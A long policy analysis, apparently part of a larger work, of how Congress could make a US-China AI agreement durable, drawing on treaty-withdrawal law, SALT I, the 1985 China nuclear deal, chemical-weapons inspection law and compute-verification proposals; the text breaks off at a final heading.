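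The finding is less reassuring for an AI agreement than for an alliance. Many agreements let either side withdraw after giving notice. A government that does so hasn't legally breached the agreement, but its partner still loses the benefit.

*Hello, Goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2019), a newer study that also covers lawful departures, counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, or when an important member had already left. Nationalism did not explain the general pattern. When two rivals make an agreement, their foreign policy preferences are already far apart.

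### Goldwater v. Carter

In the nineteenth century, presidents usually got approval from Congress or the Senate before ending a treaty, but in the twentieth they increasingly acted alone. The most important legal challenge to this practice arose from a decision about China.

On 15 December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would recognize the government in Beijing and end the mutual defense treaty with Taiwan. The treaty allowed either side to leave on one year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed their consent. In October 1979 a district judge ruled that ending the treaty required approval by either two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both chambers. An appeals court reversed the ruling. In December the Supreme Court ordered the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, dismissed without hearing argument, and the treaty ended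 on 1 January 1980.

The justices did not agree on a reason. Four thought the dispute was a political question that courts should leave to the other two branches. Justice Lewis Powell thought a court could decide such a case, but only after Congress had confronted the president, and the Senate had never taken a final vote on the matter. Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, because the decision to end the treaty followed from the president's power to recognize foreign governments.

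The Court therefore left the question open, and presidents have treated that as permission to leave treaties without Congress's approval. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, and a judge dismissed a lawsuit by 32 House members challenging the withdrawal. Powell's opinion suggests that Congress would have a better case if it had passed a law against leaving, as it has since done for NATO.

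Congress protected Taiwan more effectively by legislating. In April 1979, while the mutual defense treaty with Taiwan was still in force, Carter signed the Taiwan Relations Act, which makes it American policy to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons. Presidents still decide which weapons to sell and when, so the Act is much weaker than an alliance. But the treaty was in force for only about 25 years. The Act has been in force for 47, because no president can end it by sending a notice.

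### Whether an agreement approved by law needs a law to end it

Some scholars, including the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway, believe that congressional-executive agreements are generally harder for a president to leave than treaties. Only a new statute can repeal a statute, so a president should need Congress's consent to end an agreement that Congress approved by law. Yoo (2011), in *Rational Treaties*, agrees that these agreements are harder to leave but thinks treaties are better at showing a president's intentions at the start. Persuading two thirds of the Senate takes more political effort, so the other country can learn more from a president's willingness to do it.

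The argument fails to separate the agreement from the law that approved it. A president who gives notice under a withdrawal clause ends only the agreement and leaves the law in place. The legal scholar Curtis Bradley has questioned the doctrine on such grounds. Nyarko cites Koremenos's finding that 70 percent of a random sample of international agreements contained withdrawal clauses.

Presidents have acted on Bradley's view. The United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948 under a joint resolution that reserved the right to leave on one year's notice and required the country to pay its dues for the current year. Trump gave notice in January 2025, and Congress didn't stop the withdrawal from taking effect a year later, even though the dues were still unpaid.

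The law that remains after an agreement ends may also have little effect. The main provisions of the act that implemented NAFTA would cease to apply to any country that stopped being a party to the agreement. Such a clause makes sense for tariffs, because a country has little reason to keep its rates low for a partner that no longer does the same. But it would defeat the purpose of a floor statute, which should bind the executive whether or not the agreement survives. If Congress approves an AI agreement and wants certain chip restrictions to outlast it, it should put those restrictions in provisions that do not refer to the agreement.

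### Which AI promises need a treaty or a law

A law already specifies how the United States can agree to limit its military. When Congress created an arms control agency in 1961, members worried that it might bargain away American weapons. They added a provision, now at 22 U.S.C. 2573, that requires either an Article II treaty or a new law before the government takes any action that would oblige it to cut or limit its armed forces or armaments. Congress later narrowed the requirement to limits that bind the country "in a militarily significant manner".

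The provision does not define armaments. A ceiling on the number of autonomous drones would clearly count as a limit on armaments. Computing power is harder to classify because the same chips can serve a hospital or a missile program. The ABM Treaty limited radars as well as missiles, and it measured some radars by multiplying their average power in watts by the area of the antenna. TPP is a similar measure of capacity, so a cap on computers that the Pentagon uses to run weapons could reasonably count as an arms limit. A cap on commercial data centers looks more like regulation of industry, unless it is so broad that it also stops the armed forces from training their own models.

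| AI promise | Does section 2573 require a treaty or a law? | What could a president do alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI accidents | No | Make the promise and carry it out |
| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | Probably not, unless it rules out a type of weapon | Order the armed forces to comply |
| Limit the number of autonomous weapons | Yes, if the limit is militarily significant | Announce a non-binding limit |
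| Cap the computing power of the armed forces | Arguably | Announce a non-binding limit |
| Cap the computing power of private companies | Probably not | Promise it, but he would need a law to impose a general cap |

The provision covers only actions that "obligate" the United States. This leaves a large gap, because a president can avoid it by calling a promise political rather than legally binding. The provision also refers to actions under "this chapter or any other Act", so a president who relied on his constitutional powers alone could claim that it did not apply. The *Youngstown* framework would make that claim difficult to defend, but few people would have standing to sue, as with other limits on presidents.

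If a president does need Congress's approval, a treaty faces different obstacles from an ordinary bill. In a full Senate, 34 members can defeat a treaty. It takes 41 to filibuster a bill, but a bill must also pass the House. Since 1991, the Senate has declared in resolutions approving several arms treaties that it will consider significant arms limits only as treaties. A president who sent Congress a military AI agreement as an ordinary bill could therefore lose the votes of senators who had no objection to its terms.

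### SALT I and the Jackson amendment

Congress has approved a major arms agreement with a rival by ordinary law. On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses and had no end date. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers while the two sides negotiated a permanent agreement. Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate as a treaty. He submitted the Interim Agreement to both chambers for approval by joint resolution, because the 1961 provision allowed either a treaty or a law.

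The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missile launchers and the United States with 1,054. Nixon's officials defended the difference by pointing to American advantages in weapons that the agreement did not limit, such as bombers and missiles with several warheads. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington, accepted the freeze for five years but did not want it to become the model for a permanent treaty. He proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a treaty that would not set lower limits on intercontinental forces for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 to 35 and then passed the resolution by 88 to 2. Nixon signed it on 30 September.

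The Jackson amendment resembles a floor statute, since it set a minimum for terms that presidents had not yet negotiated. It was a request without legal force, but the next two presidents followed it. In November 1974 Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side, and the SALT II treaty that Carter signed in 1979 kept them equal.

The amendment lasted because the next agreement would have to come back to the Senate. The 56 senators who voted for the amendment were far more than the 34 needed to defeat a treaty, so Ford and Carter had little reason to negotiate one that ignored it. Even so, the Senate never approved Carter's treaty. He asked the Senate to put it aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

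The two Moscow agreements also support Koremenos's objection to judging agreements by how long they last. The treaty lasted thirty years and ended because an American president chose to leave it. The Interim Agreement lasted five years, but its negotiators had planned it as a stopgap. When it expired in October 1977, both governments had already said they would keep observing its limits while the talks continued.

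Congress could attach a similar request to the 2026 chip bills, asking presidents never to accept an AI agreement that limits the United States more than China. The request would matter only for agreements that need Congress's approval. Trump and Xi have so far put their understandings on AI into fact sheets and public statements, which the Senate does not vote on.

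## Writing verification terms into law

Verification terms are the inspections, reports and technical checks by which each side confirms that the other complies. They need legislation sooner than most other parts of an AI agreement. A president can warn Beijing of an AI accident on his own authority. He could also promise Xi that Chinese inspectors may visit American data centers, but companies own most of them and are free to refuse unless a law provides for the inspections.

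### Searches, secrets and compensation

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1975 a federal safety inspector came to Bill Barlow's plumbing and electrical business in Idaho without a warrant, and Barlow turned him away. Congress had authorized warrantless inspections, but the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that the government needed a warrant. The government could get one without evidence that Barlow had broken a rule, by showing a judge that it had chosen his business under a neutral plan. The Court has exempted a few closely regulated trades, such as selling guns or liquor, but data centers have no comparable history of regulation.

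Trade secrets raise a separate problem, because the Constitution treats them as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company could be owed compensation for the disclosure of research data that the government had promised by law to keep secret. An AI company's main secret is its model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the system behaves, and a leak could cost the company billions of dollars.

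The government may have to compensate a property owner for installing even a small monitoring device. *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) concerned a New York law that made landlords accept cable television equipment on their buildings. The Court held that a permanent installation by an outsider takes property, however little space it occupies. It suggested that a law requiring owners to install their own equipment, such as smoke detectors, would be different. Congress could therefore avoid many claims by ordering AI companies to buy and own the sensors.

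A treaty cannot remove these rights, but an owner can waive them. From 1988, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Utah owned by Hercules, a private company. Hercules made missile parts for the Pentagon, so it had little reason to refuse. An AI company would have more reason to refuse, because the inspectors would come from the country where its main foreign competitors are based.

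### The nuclear agreement with China

Congress has faced the problem of verification in China before, with the 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. American companies wanted to sell reactors, and members of Congress wanted assurance that China would not use them for weapons or pass the technology on. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* shows that the negotiators left most of the verification for later. China refused International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of American supplies, so the agreement stated that safeguards between two nuclear-weapon states "are not required" and committed the two governments to arranging visits and exchanges of information.

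China's assurances that it would not help other countries build bombs were even vaguer. Representative Edward Markey told a House committee that the assurances consisted of an American ambassador's notes, to which Chinese officials had reportedly nodded.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act lists the terms a nuclear cooperation agreement must contain, including guarantees of safeguards and an American right to approve the reprocessing of fuel. An agreement that meets every requirement can take effect unless Congress disapproves it. If the president exempts an agreement from any requirement, both chambers must approve it. This is close to a legal minimum for verification, except that the president decides which of the two procedures applies. Reagan submitted the nuclear agreement with China as one that met every requirement, and Markey argued that it did not.

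Senator John Glenn and Representative Edward Feighan proposed bills to require checks modeled on the IAEA's inspections. The administration opposed both but accepted a milder condition, which Congress passed that December by voice vote in the Senate and by 307 to 112 in the House. The resulting law, *Public Law 99-183* (1985), approved the agreement but barred any export license under it until the president certified three things:

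- The arrangements for visits and information were "designed to be effective" in keeping American supplies in peaceful use.
- China had supplied more information about its nonproliferation policies and was not violating an American law against nuclear exports to countries that spread nuclear weapons.
- The United States remained free to refuse if China asked to reprocess American fuel.

The president also had to report on China's record and then wait until Congress had been in session for 30 days. The bar applied "notwithstanding" any international agreement, so China could not claim that the 1985 agreement entitled it to a license.

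When Reagan signed the law, he pointed out that the decision to certify belonged "exclusively to the President". He never certified, and neither did George H. W. Bush.

The condition on China's conduct was harder to meet than the one on visits. Negotiators initialed a memorandum on visits in June 1987, only eighteen months after the law passed. But Bill Clinton later conceded that the United States had held back because of contacts between Chinese entities and Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. Markey and his allies could easily have attacked a president who certified while reports of those contacts were circulating. After Tiananmen, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and required another certification, about China's assurances that it was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

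The politics changed in 1997, when China asked the United States to put the agreement into effect and Clinton's officials considered making it the centerpiece of Jiang Zemin's state visit that October. Westinghouse and other companies lobbied for access to a market worth as much as $50 billion. In the weeks before the summit, China joined a committee of nuclear exporters and promised in writing not to begin new nuclear projects in Iran. Sixty-two House members had urged Clinton not to certify. In November the House voted 393 to 29 to extend the review from 30 days to 120, but the extension never took effect. Clinton certified on 12 January 1998, and the review ended on 18 March without Congress enacting a law to stop him.

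Clinton (1998) wrote in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* that the United States would have the right to the information it needed to inventory everything it supplied, and could confirm the use of those items through visits. But the two governments had not yet signed the memorandum that granted these rights, and did so only in May. The memorandum called for annual visits to reactors and for the two sides to "consult" if their records disagreed. Congress had required the president to certify only that the arrangements were designed to be effective, so the certification could be true even if the arrangements later failed.

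### What the condition achieved, and its price

The condition lasted twelve years, under three presidents, because exports stayed illegal until a president acted, whereas an arms sale goes ahead if Congress does nothing.

But it was never a strong barrier against a determined president. Once Clinton wanted the agreement in force, he made the certification within three months of the summit and lifted the Tiananmen suspension at the same time.

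It is hard to say how much the law changed China's behavior. China joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992, pledged in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards, and issued new export regulations in 1997. It also canceled a uranium plant for Iran. Other American sanctions and the wish for better relations encouraged these steps too, but China seems to have taken the ones just before the 1997 summit in exchange for the certification.

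The law delayed American sales much more than it delayed Chinese nuclear power, because China bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia during those years. The first large American sale came only in 2007, when Westinghouse contracted to supply four reactors in a deal worth about $8 billion. Some of that delay came from a separate dispute over technology transfers. After 1998 the Energy Department held up 16 applications because Washington wanted a blanket assurance that China would not pass the technology on, while Beijing offered assurances case by case.

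China got no guarantee in return for waiting. The acting chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had warned Reagan that one provision of the agreement would limit Congress's freedom to pass later laws on nuclear trade. Congress responded by making every export subject to the American law in force on the day of export. Four years later, Congress used that freedom to suspend cooperation altogether. A Chinese negotiator who accepted inspections in return for chips would face the same risk unless the law also limited new restrictions with the kind of ceiling that would protect H200 sales.

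For AI, Congress could borrow the structure of section 123. It could set the minimum verification terms it would accept, let an agreement that met them go ahead after a waiting period, and require a vote on any agreement that fell short. The penalty for falling short would have to involve something Congress controls, which in the nuclear case was export licenses. If an AI agreement involved no exports, Congress could withhold the money and legal powers the president would need to carry out the American side.

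### The chemical weapons law of 1998

The nuclear agreement was mainly about inspecting China, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also required the United States to open its own industry to foreign inspectors. After the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, Congress took another eighteen months to pass the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which let inspectors into private plants. The act addresses almost every legal question that data center inspections would raise.

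An inspection starts with a request for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine visit, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if the plant is on the list of plants that must report and inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. Inspectors can make only one routine visit a year to most of these plants.

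A challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The two standards would work badly for AI. A hidden data center would not be on any list, so China would need to supply enough evidence to convince an American judge, and might have to reveal how it got that evidence.

The law protects the companies being inspected. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team. Nobody from the federal environmental or workplace safety agencies may join, so companies need not fear that a weapons inspection will lead to a pollution fine. Inspectors may not examine prices, personnel files or research data unless the treaty requires it. A company that loses trade secrets can sue the United States for compensation. Once the company makes a basic case, the government must disprove it. If an inspector's conduct led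 to such a payment, the law requires sanctions against that inspector for at least ten years.

Congress weakened the treaty in two other places. Section 307 lets the president refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security, although the treaty gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. Section 304(f) forbids sending samples to a laboratory outside the United States, so inspectors who suspected an American plant would have to test samples with equipment they brought or in American laboratories.

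Both provisions have lasted. The U.S. Code still gives the president the power to refuse inspections, in the 1998 wording, and four more presidents have since held that power. A president can choose not to use it, but cannot let a sample leave the country unless Congress changes the law, even if allowing it would persuade another government to accept the same treatment. A statute can preserve weak verification terms as firmly as strong ones, and companies and security agencies, which like weak terms, have good reason to defend them.

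The inspections also depend on the treaty, much as the NAFTA law depended on NAFTA. To get a warrant for a routine inspection, the government must show that the treaty is in force for the United States, so a president could end these warrants by withdrawing from the treaty. An AI law could avoid this by authorizing American inspectors to enter data centers whether or not the agreement is in force, and making only the presence of Chinese inspectors depend on it.

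### The exclusion for atomic energy inspections

Writers on AI often look to the IAEA as a model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one to see which might work for AI. US practice with the agency also includes a very broad exception.

As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States does not have to accept IAEA inspections, but it has agreed to some to persuade other countries to accept them. In 1998 it signed an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance to the United States, along with related places and information, and the U.S. government decides what falls under the exclusion. The Senate approved the protocol, including this exclusion, in 2004. Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol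 took effect in 2009.

China has similar freedom. It gives the agency a list of facilities open to inspection and may leave others off, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both governments are therefore used to inspections that exclude military work.

The same exclusion would do far more damage to an AI agreement. Reactors that make plutonium for weapons are usually separate from those that generate civilian power, but a single data center can serve online shoppers and the Pentagon on the same day. An administration could close a whole data center to inspectors because of one classified contract, and the company that owned it might be glad to avoid inspection.

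Congress could limit the exclusion by quantity, much as it limits the president's override for arms sales to a yearly dollar amount. Each country could keep a fixed amount of computing power, measured in total processing performance (TPP), away from inspectors and would have to account for everything above that amount. The size of this reserve would be one of the most important terms in the agreement, because a government that wanted to cheat would use the uninspected computing power to do it.

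### What inspectors would need to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that each side's declared computing follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centers.

They describe six ways to do this. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Suppose a data center's power use suggests that its chips ran at full capacity for a month, but the company's declared jobs account for only 60 percent of that computing. Inspectors would ask about the other 40 percent. They could also test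 whether a declared job was real by rerunning part of it on chips that both sides trust.

The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and his colleagues expect that a government could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. If Congress required a particular device in 2027, it might therefore write a weak method into law, as it did with chemical samples. If it left the choice to the Commerce Department, a later administration could accept a method that is easy to evade. A reasonable compromise would be to name the methods that work now and let officials replace one only after independent tests showed that the new method was harder to evade.

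The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers believe that building superhuman AI with current methods would probably end in human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, include a full draft text. It would allow large groups of AI chips only in monitored facilities, with a limit equal to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824:

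16 × 15,824 = 253,184

This is about one forty-seventh of the 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule on overseas data centers. The limit is so low because many small groups of chips could otherwise do together what a large one may not. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ of the relevant operations per second:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

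Anyone who stayed just under the limit would need at least two years to complete a forbidden run. But the rule would apply to universities and ordinary companies as well as large AI developers, so the government would need legal authority over thousands of owners.

Scher and his colleagues would also require written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector before any training run above 10²² operations. This would give a Chinese official a veto over an American company's training run. Congress would have to go beyond an ordinary inspection law and forbid such runs without that approval, and a company could argue that Congress cannot legally give a foreign government that decision. Scher and his colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

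### Which terms need a statute

| Term | What a president can do under existing law | What he needs from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Attach reporting conditions to exports | A lasting duty on American owners to report their chips |
| Location checks | Require them for exported chips | Authority over chips that never leave the country |
| Data center access | Open government sites, and private ones whose owners agree | Warrants for use when owners refuse |
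| Sensors and network devices | Install them in government data centers | A duty on private owners to install them, or money to compensate owners |
| Protection for secrets | Negotiate rules on what inspectors may see and keep | Compensation for leaks |
| Whistleblowers | Decline to prosecute them | Immunity that a later president cannot withdraw |
| Jointly run data center | Negotiate its location and rules | Money to build and staff it |

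A registry of data centers should come first, because without one a judge can't check whether inspectors chose a site neutrally. Joe Biden tried to start a registry in October 2023 with an executive order that required companies to report large computing clusters. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilization. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

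A registry might be easier to pass and keep if it also served American purposes, such as catching smugglers or investigating AI accidents. Many of the checks proposed for international agreements would suit domestic regulation too, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). American officials would then still have a use for the registry if the agreement with China collapsed.

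Whistleblowers need more legal protection than the proposals suggest. An engineer who tells a Chinese inspector that her company is hiding a training run has given a trade secret to an agent of a foreign government. That could count as economic espionage, which is punishable by up to 15 years in prison. A 2016 law protects employees who report suspected violations of law in confidence to American officials, but it does not cover reports to a foreign or joint inspectorate. It also would not protect her if the hidden run broke only a promise that Congress had never enacted into law.

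### Protecting what inspectors see

Under the institute's draft, developers would have to show inspectors all their training code and data, but inspectors could not take any of it away. That restriction does little to protect the ideas in the code, because an expert who has read a competitor's training code for a day will remember the best ones.

One option is to use software to check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines this approach, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) summarizes it. Both sides read and approve a checking program. The program then runs on one side's private data, and the other side sees only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has shown with the AI company Anthropic and Britain's AI Security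 Institute that two organizations can do this without revealing their data to each other. The method uses confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips.

Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial secrets but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. For state secrets, he suggests adding a neutral data center that both governments guard. While an American company trains a model, the company's hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that identify the data without revealing it. The company would later bring the data to the neutral center. If the data matched the codes, inspectors would know it was the real data and could run their tests there. The tests would also stay secret, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge. Harack expects a full system to take a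 few years to develop.

Congress could accidentally obstruct this work. Baker and his colleagues warn that governments may have to replace chips that are not secure enough for verification. The date rule in the April text of AI OVERWATCH would stop American companies from selling new, fast chips with better verification features to Chinese data centers, even if both governments wanted the sales. A narrow exception for jointly guarded hardware would allow a shared data center without reopening ordinary sales.

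### Why location tracking is not yet mutual

The Chip Security Act would put one of these tools, location checks, into American law. One way to check a chip's location is to have a server at a known site send it a message, which the chip answers with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the time the answer takes limits how far away the chip can be. If it takes 10 milliseconds:

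200,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in Beijing, provided nobody has copied its key.

Only the US government would receive the information. Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants exported chips "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", as Eastland reported. Nvidia's own tracking software also supports audits by the US government. China would learn nothing about the far larger number of chips in American data centers, nor would the United States learn about the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China.

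China also has reason to distrust a tracking system that the United States designs alone. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Mutual verification would require Chinese engineers to examine the tracking mechanism and confirm that it reported only what the two governments had agreed. Even then, the mechanism would show where a chip was, but not whether it was training a banned model.

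One-sided tracking could still be useful if the two governments later agreed to exchange lists of their chips. The Commerce Department could compare China's list with its records of American exports and ask about any chips missing from the list. Beijing would have no such records of chips in the United States, so before handing over its list it would probably ask for a registry of American data centers, which none of the three chip bills would create.

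## Compute caps, chip supply and money promised to a rival

A registry would show both governments how much computing power American companies have. A president who promised Beijing to limit that power would need another law that binds private companies. A promise to supply China with chips would require a law limiting the Commerce Department, and a promise to fund a shared project would require an appropriation.

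### A cap on training runs

No existing statute clearly lets a president tell an American company how large a model it may train. A law granting that power would have to specify how to measure a training run, which developers the limit covers, what penalty they face for exceeding it, and who may change it later.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House text generally covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train or modify such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Developers would need a federal charter and have to open their systems and facilities to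 regulators, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose a company has 10,000 of them and gets 40 percent of their top speed:

10,000 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

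The leading developers have far more chips than that, so the pause would stop their main work.

The bill is weaker as a long-term cap, because the new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. If the secretary can raise it, a president who dislikes the cap could appoint someone to raise it a thousandfold, and it would restrain almost nobody. Congress could prevent this by allowing the secretary only to lower the threshold. Lowering it also makes technical sense, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations, which makes any fixed cap looser over time.

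Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, say in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence anywhere. Like the Jackson amendment, that would set a goal for presidents without requiring them to achieve it.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its chances will be better in the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. But Senate Democrats would still need four more votes to end a filibuster and eleven more to override a veto, and Trump has ruled out mandatory licensing of new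 models by executive order. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies opportunities for bipartisan AI laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

A more modest bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make the Energy Department test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers who refused would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The government would learn who was carrying out the largest training runs, which it would need to know before it could enforce a cap, but the bill would not limit their size.

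A cap would have richer opponents at home than a chip ban, because the ban costs Nvidia some foreign sales while a cap would limit the core business of every leading AI developer. But these companies might accept a mutual limit. Sanders collected some of their leaders' statements in the findings of another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a similar position on slowing down. Their support would probably last only as long as they believed China was complying.

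### Chips in return for safeguards abroad

The moratorium bill Sanders introduced in March 2026 would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the environment, including one that expressly ended the moratorium. Because the moratorium would continue if Congress did nothing, 41 senators could keep it in place by filibuster. The bill would also tie chip exports to other countries' AI laws.

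Section 4 would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips and other hardware for AI data centers to any country without "comparable" laws. It has no waiver. The standard is high because the American laws that other countries must match would have to provide for federal approval of AI products, a public share in the industry's wealth, and union jobs at new data centers. Few allies would qualify, and China could fall short on union jobs because its only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party. But the bill doesn't say who decides which laws are comparable. The Commerce Secretary would presumably decide, and a president who wanted the sales could get a lenient ruling.

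The office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez describes a House version with the same export ban. The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Even if it passed and China met the standard, Chinese companies would escape only this ban, and the bill would not entitle them to buy chips.

### What a promise of chips delivers

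The US government doesn't make chips, so it can promise only to let companies sell them. Sales also depend on Nvidia choosing to ship and Beijing allowing Chinese companies to buy. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, as Lau and colleagues report.

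A law that guaranteed the licenses would need to limit export restrictions, as Congress has done for food and medicine. A later Congress could still block the supply without mentioning the agreement. The text of GAIN AI in the Congressional Record (2025) called for restricting sales of less advanced chips to countries of concern "so long as United States entities are waiting" for the same chips. While American demand exceeds supply, some American buyer is nearly always waiting, so a single unfilled order could block the sales promised to China.

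A president could instead offer to let Chinese companies rent computing power in American-owned data centers. Congress might accept this more readily than chip sales because a data center's owner can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas chips delivered to China stay there. China would value the offer less for the same reason. The promise would need an exemption from the November 2026 rule on overseas data centers and from any ban on remote access that Congress adds. A version of AI OVERWATCH that lawmakers circulated in November would have permanently banned remote access to the most advanced chips.

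### Oil and reactors for North Korea

American and North Korean negotiators signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze the reactors and the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, which could produce plutonium for bombs. In return, it would get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was finished, it would also receive 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that.

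President Clinton did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty or ask Congress to approve it by law. The day before the signing, he wrote to North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange financing for the reactor project. If the project failed through no fault of North Korea's, he would provide one from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". Eighteen days after the signing, Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time since 1952.

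American taxpayers paid for only a small part of the project. The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build the reactors and buy the oil. South Korea agreed to pay 70 percent of an estimated $4.6 billion for the reactors and Japan $1 billion, while the United States had spent about $134 million by October 1998, according to the Carnegie Endowment (1998). The money Congress provided went mainly to the oil.

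Even that was hard to get. Shipments in the first three years were irregular because KEDO was often short of money, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report from Congress's auditors. By 31 July 1999 North Korea had received 1.9 million tons at a cost of about $222 million:

$222 million ÷ 1.9 million tons ≈ $117 per ton

If deliveries had followed the schedule evenly, North Korea would have been due about 1.84 million tons by that date:

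50,000 + (3 × 500,000) + (7/12 × 500,000) ≈ 1.84 million

The oil therefore arrived late, but by mid-1999 most or all of what the United States owed had come.

Congress decided each year whether to keep paying. For fiscal 1999 it threatened to refuse but gave Clinton the full $35 million he had requested. It also told him to appoint a North Korea policy coordinator, demanded reports, and attached policy conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block*. At $117 a ton, $35 million buys about 300,000 tons, so KEDO still had to find money for the other 200,000.

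Clinton had promised a set tonnage of oil, so the cost rose with the price of oil. The Congressional Research Service (2001) put the cost for 2001 at $100–120 million, or $200–240 a ton. The reactors were also late, and by 2002 few people expected them until well after 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Each year of delay meant supplying another year of oil. In 2000 Clinton's officials considered replacing one reactor with a conventional power plant, partly because the oil had become so expensive.

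George W. Bush took office in January 2001. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which would give it a second route to a bomb. KEDO suspended the oil shipments in November under American pressure. North Korea then restarted its plants, expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. KEDO later stopped work on the reactors too.

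### Whether enrichment or the new president ended it

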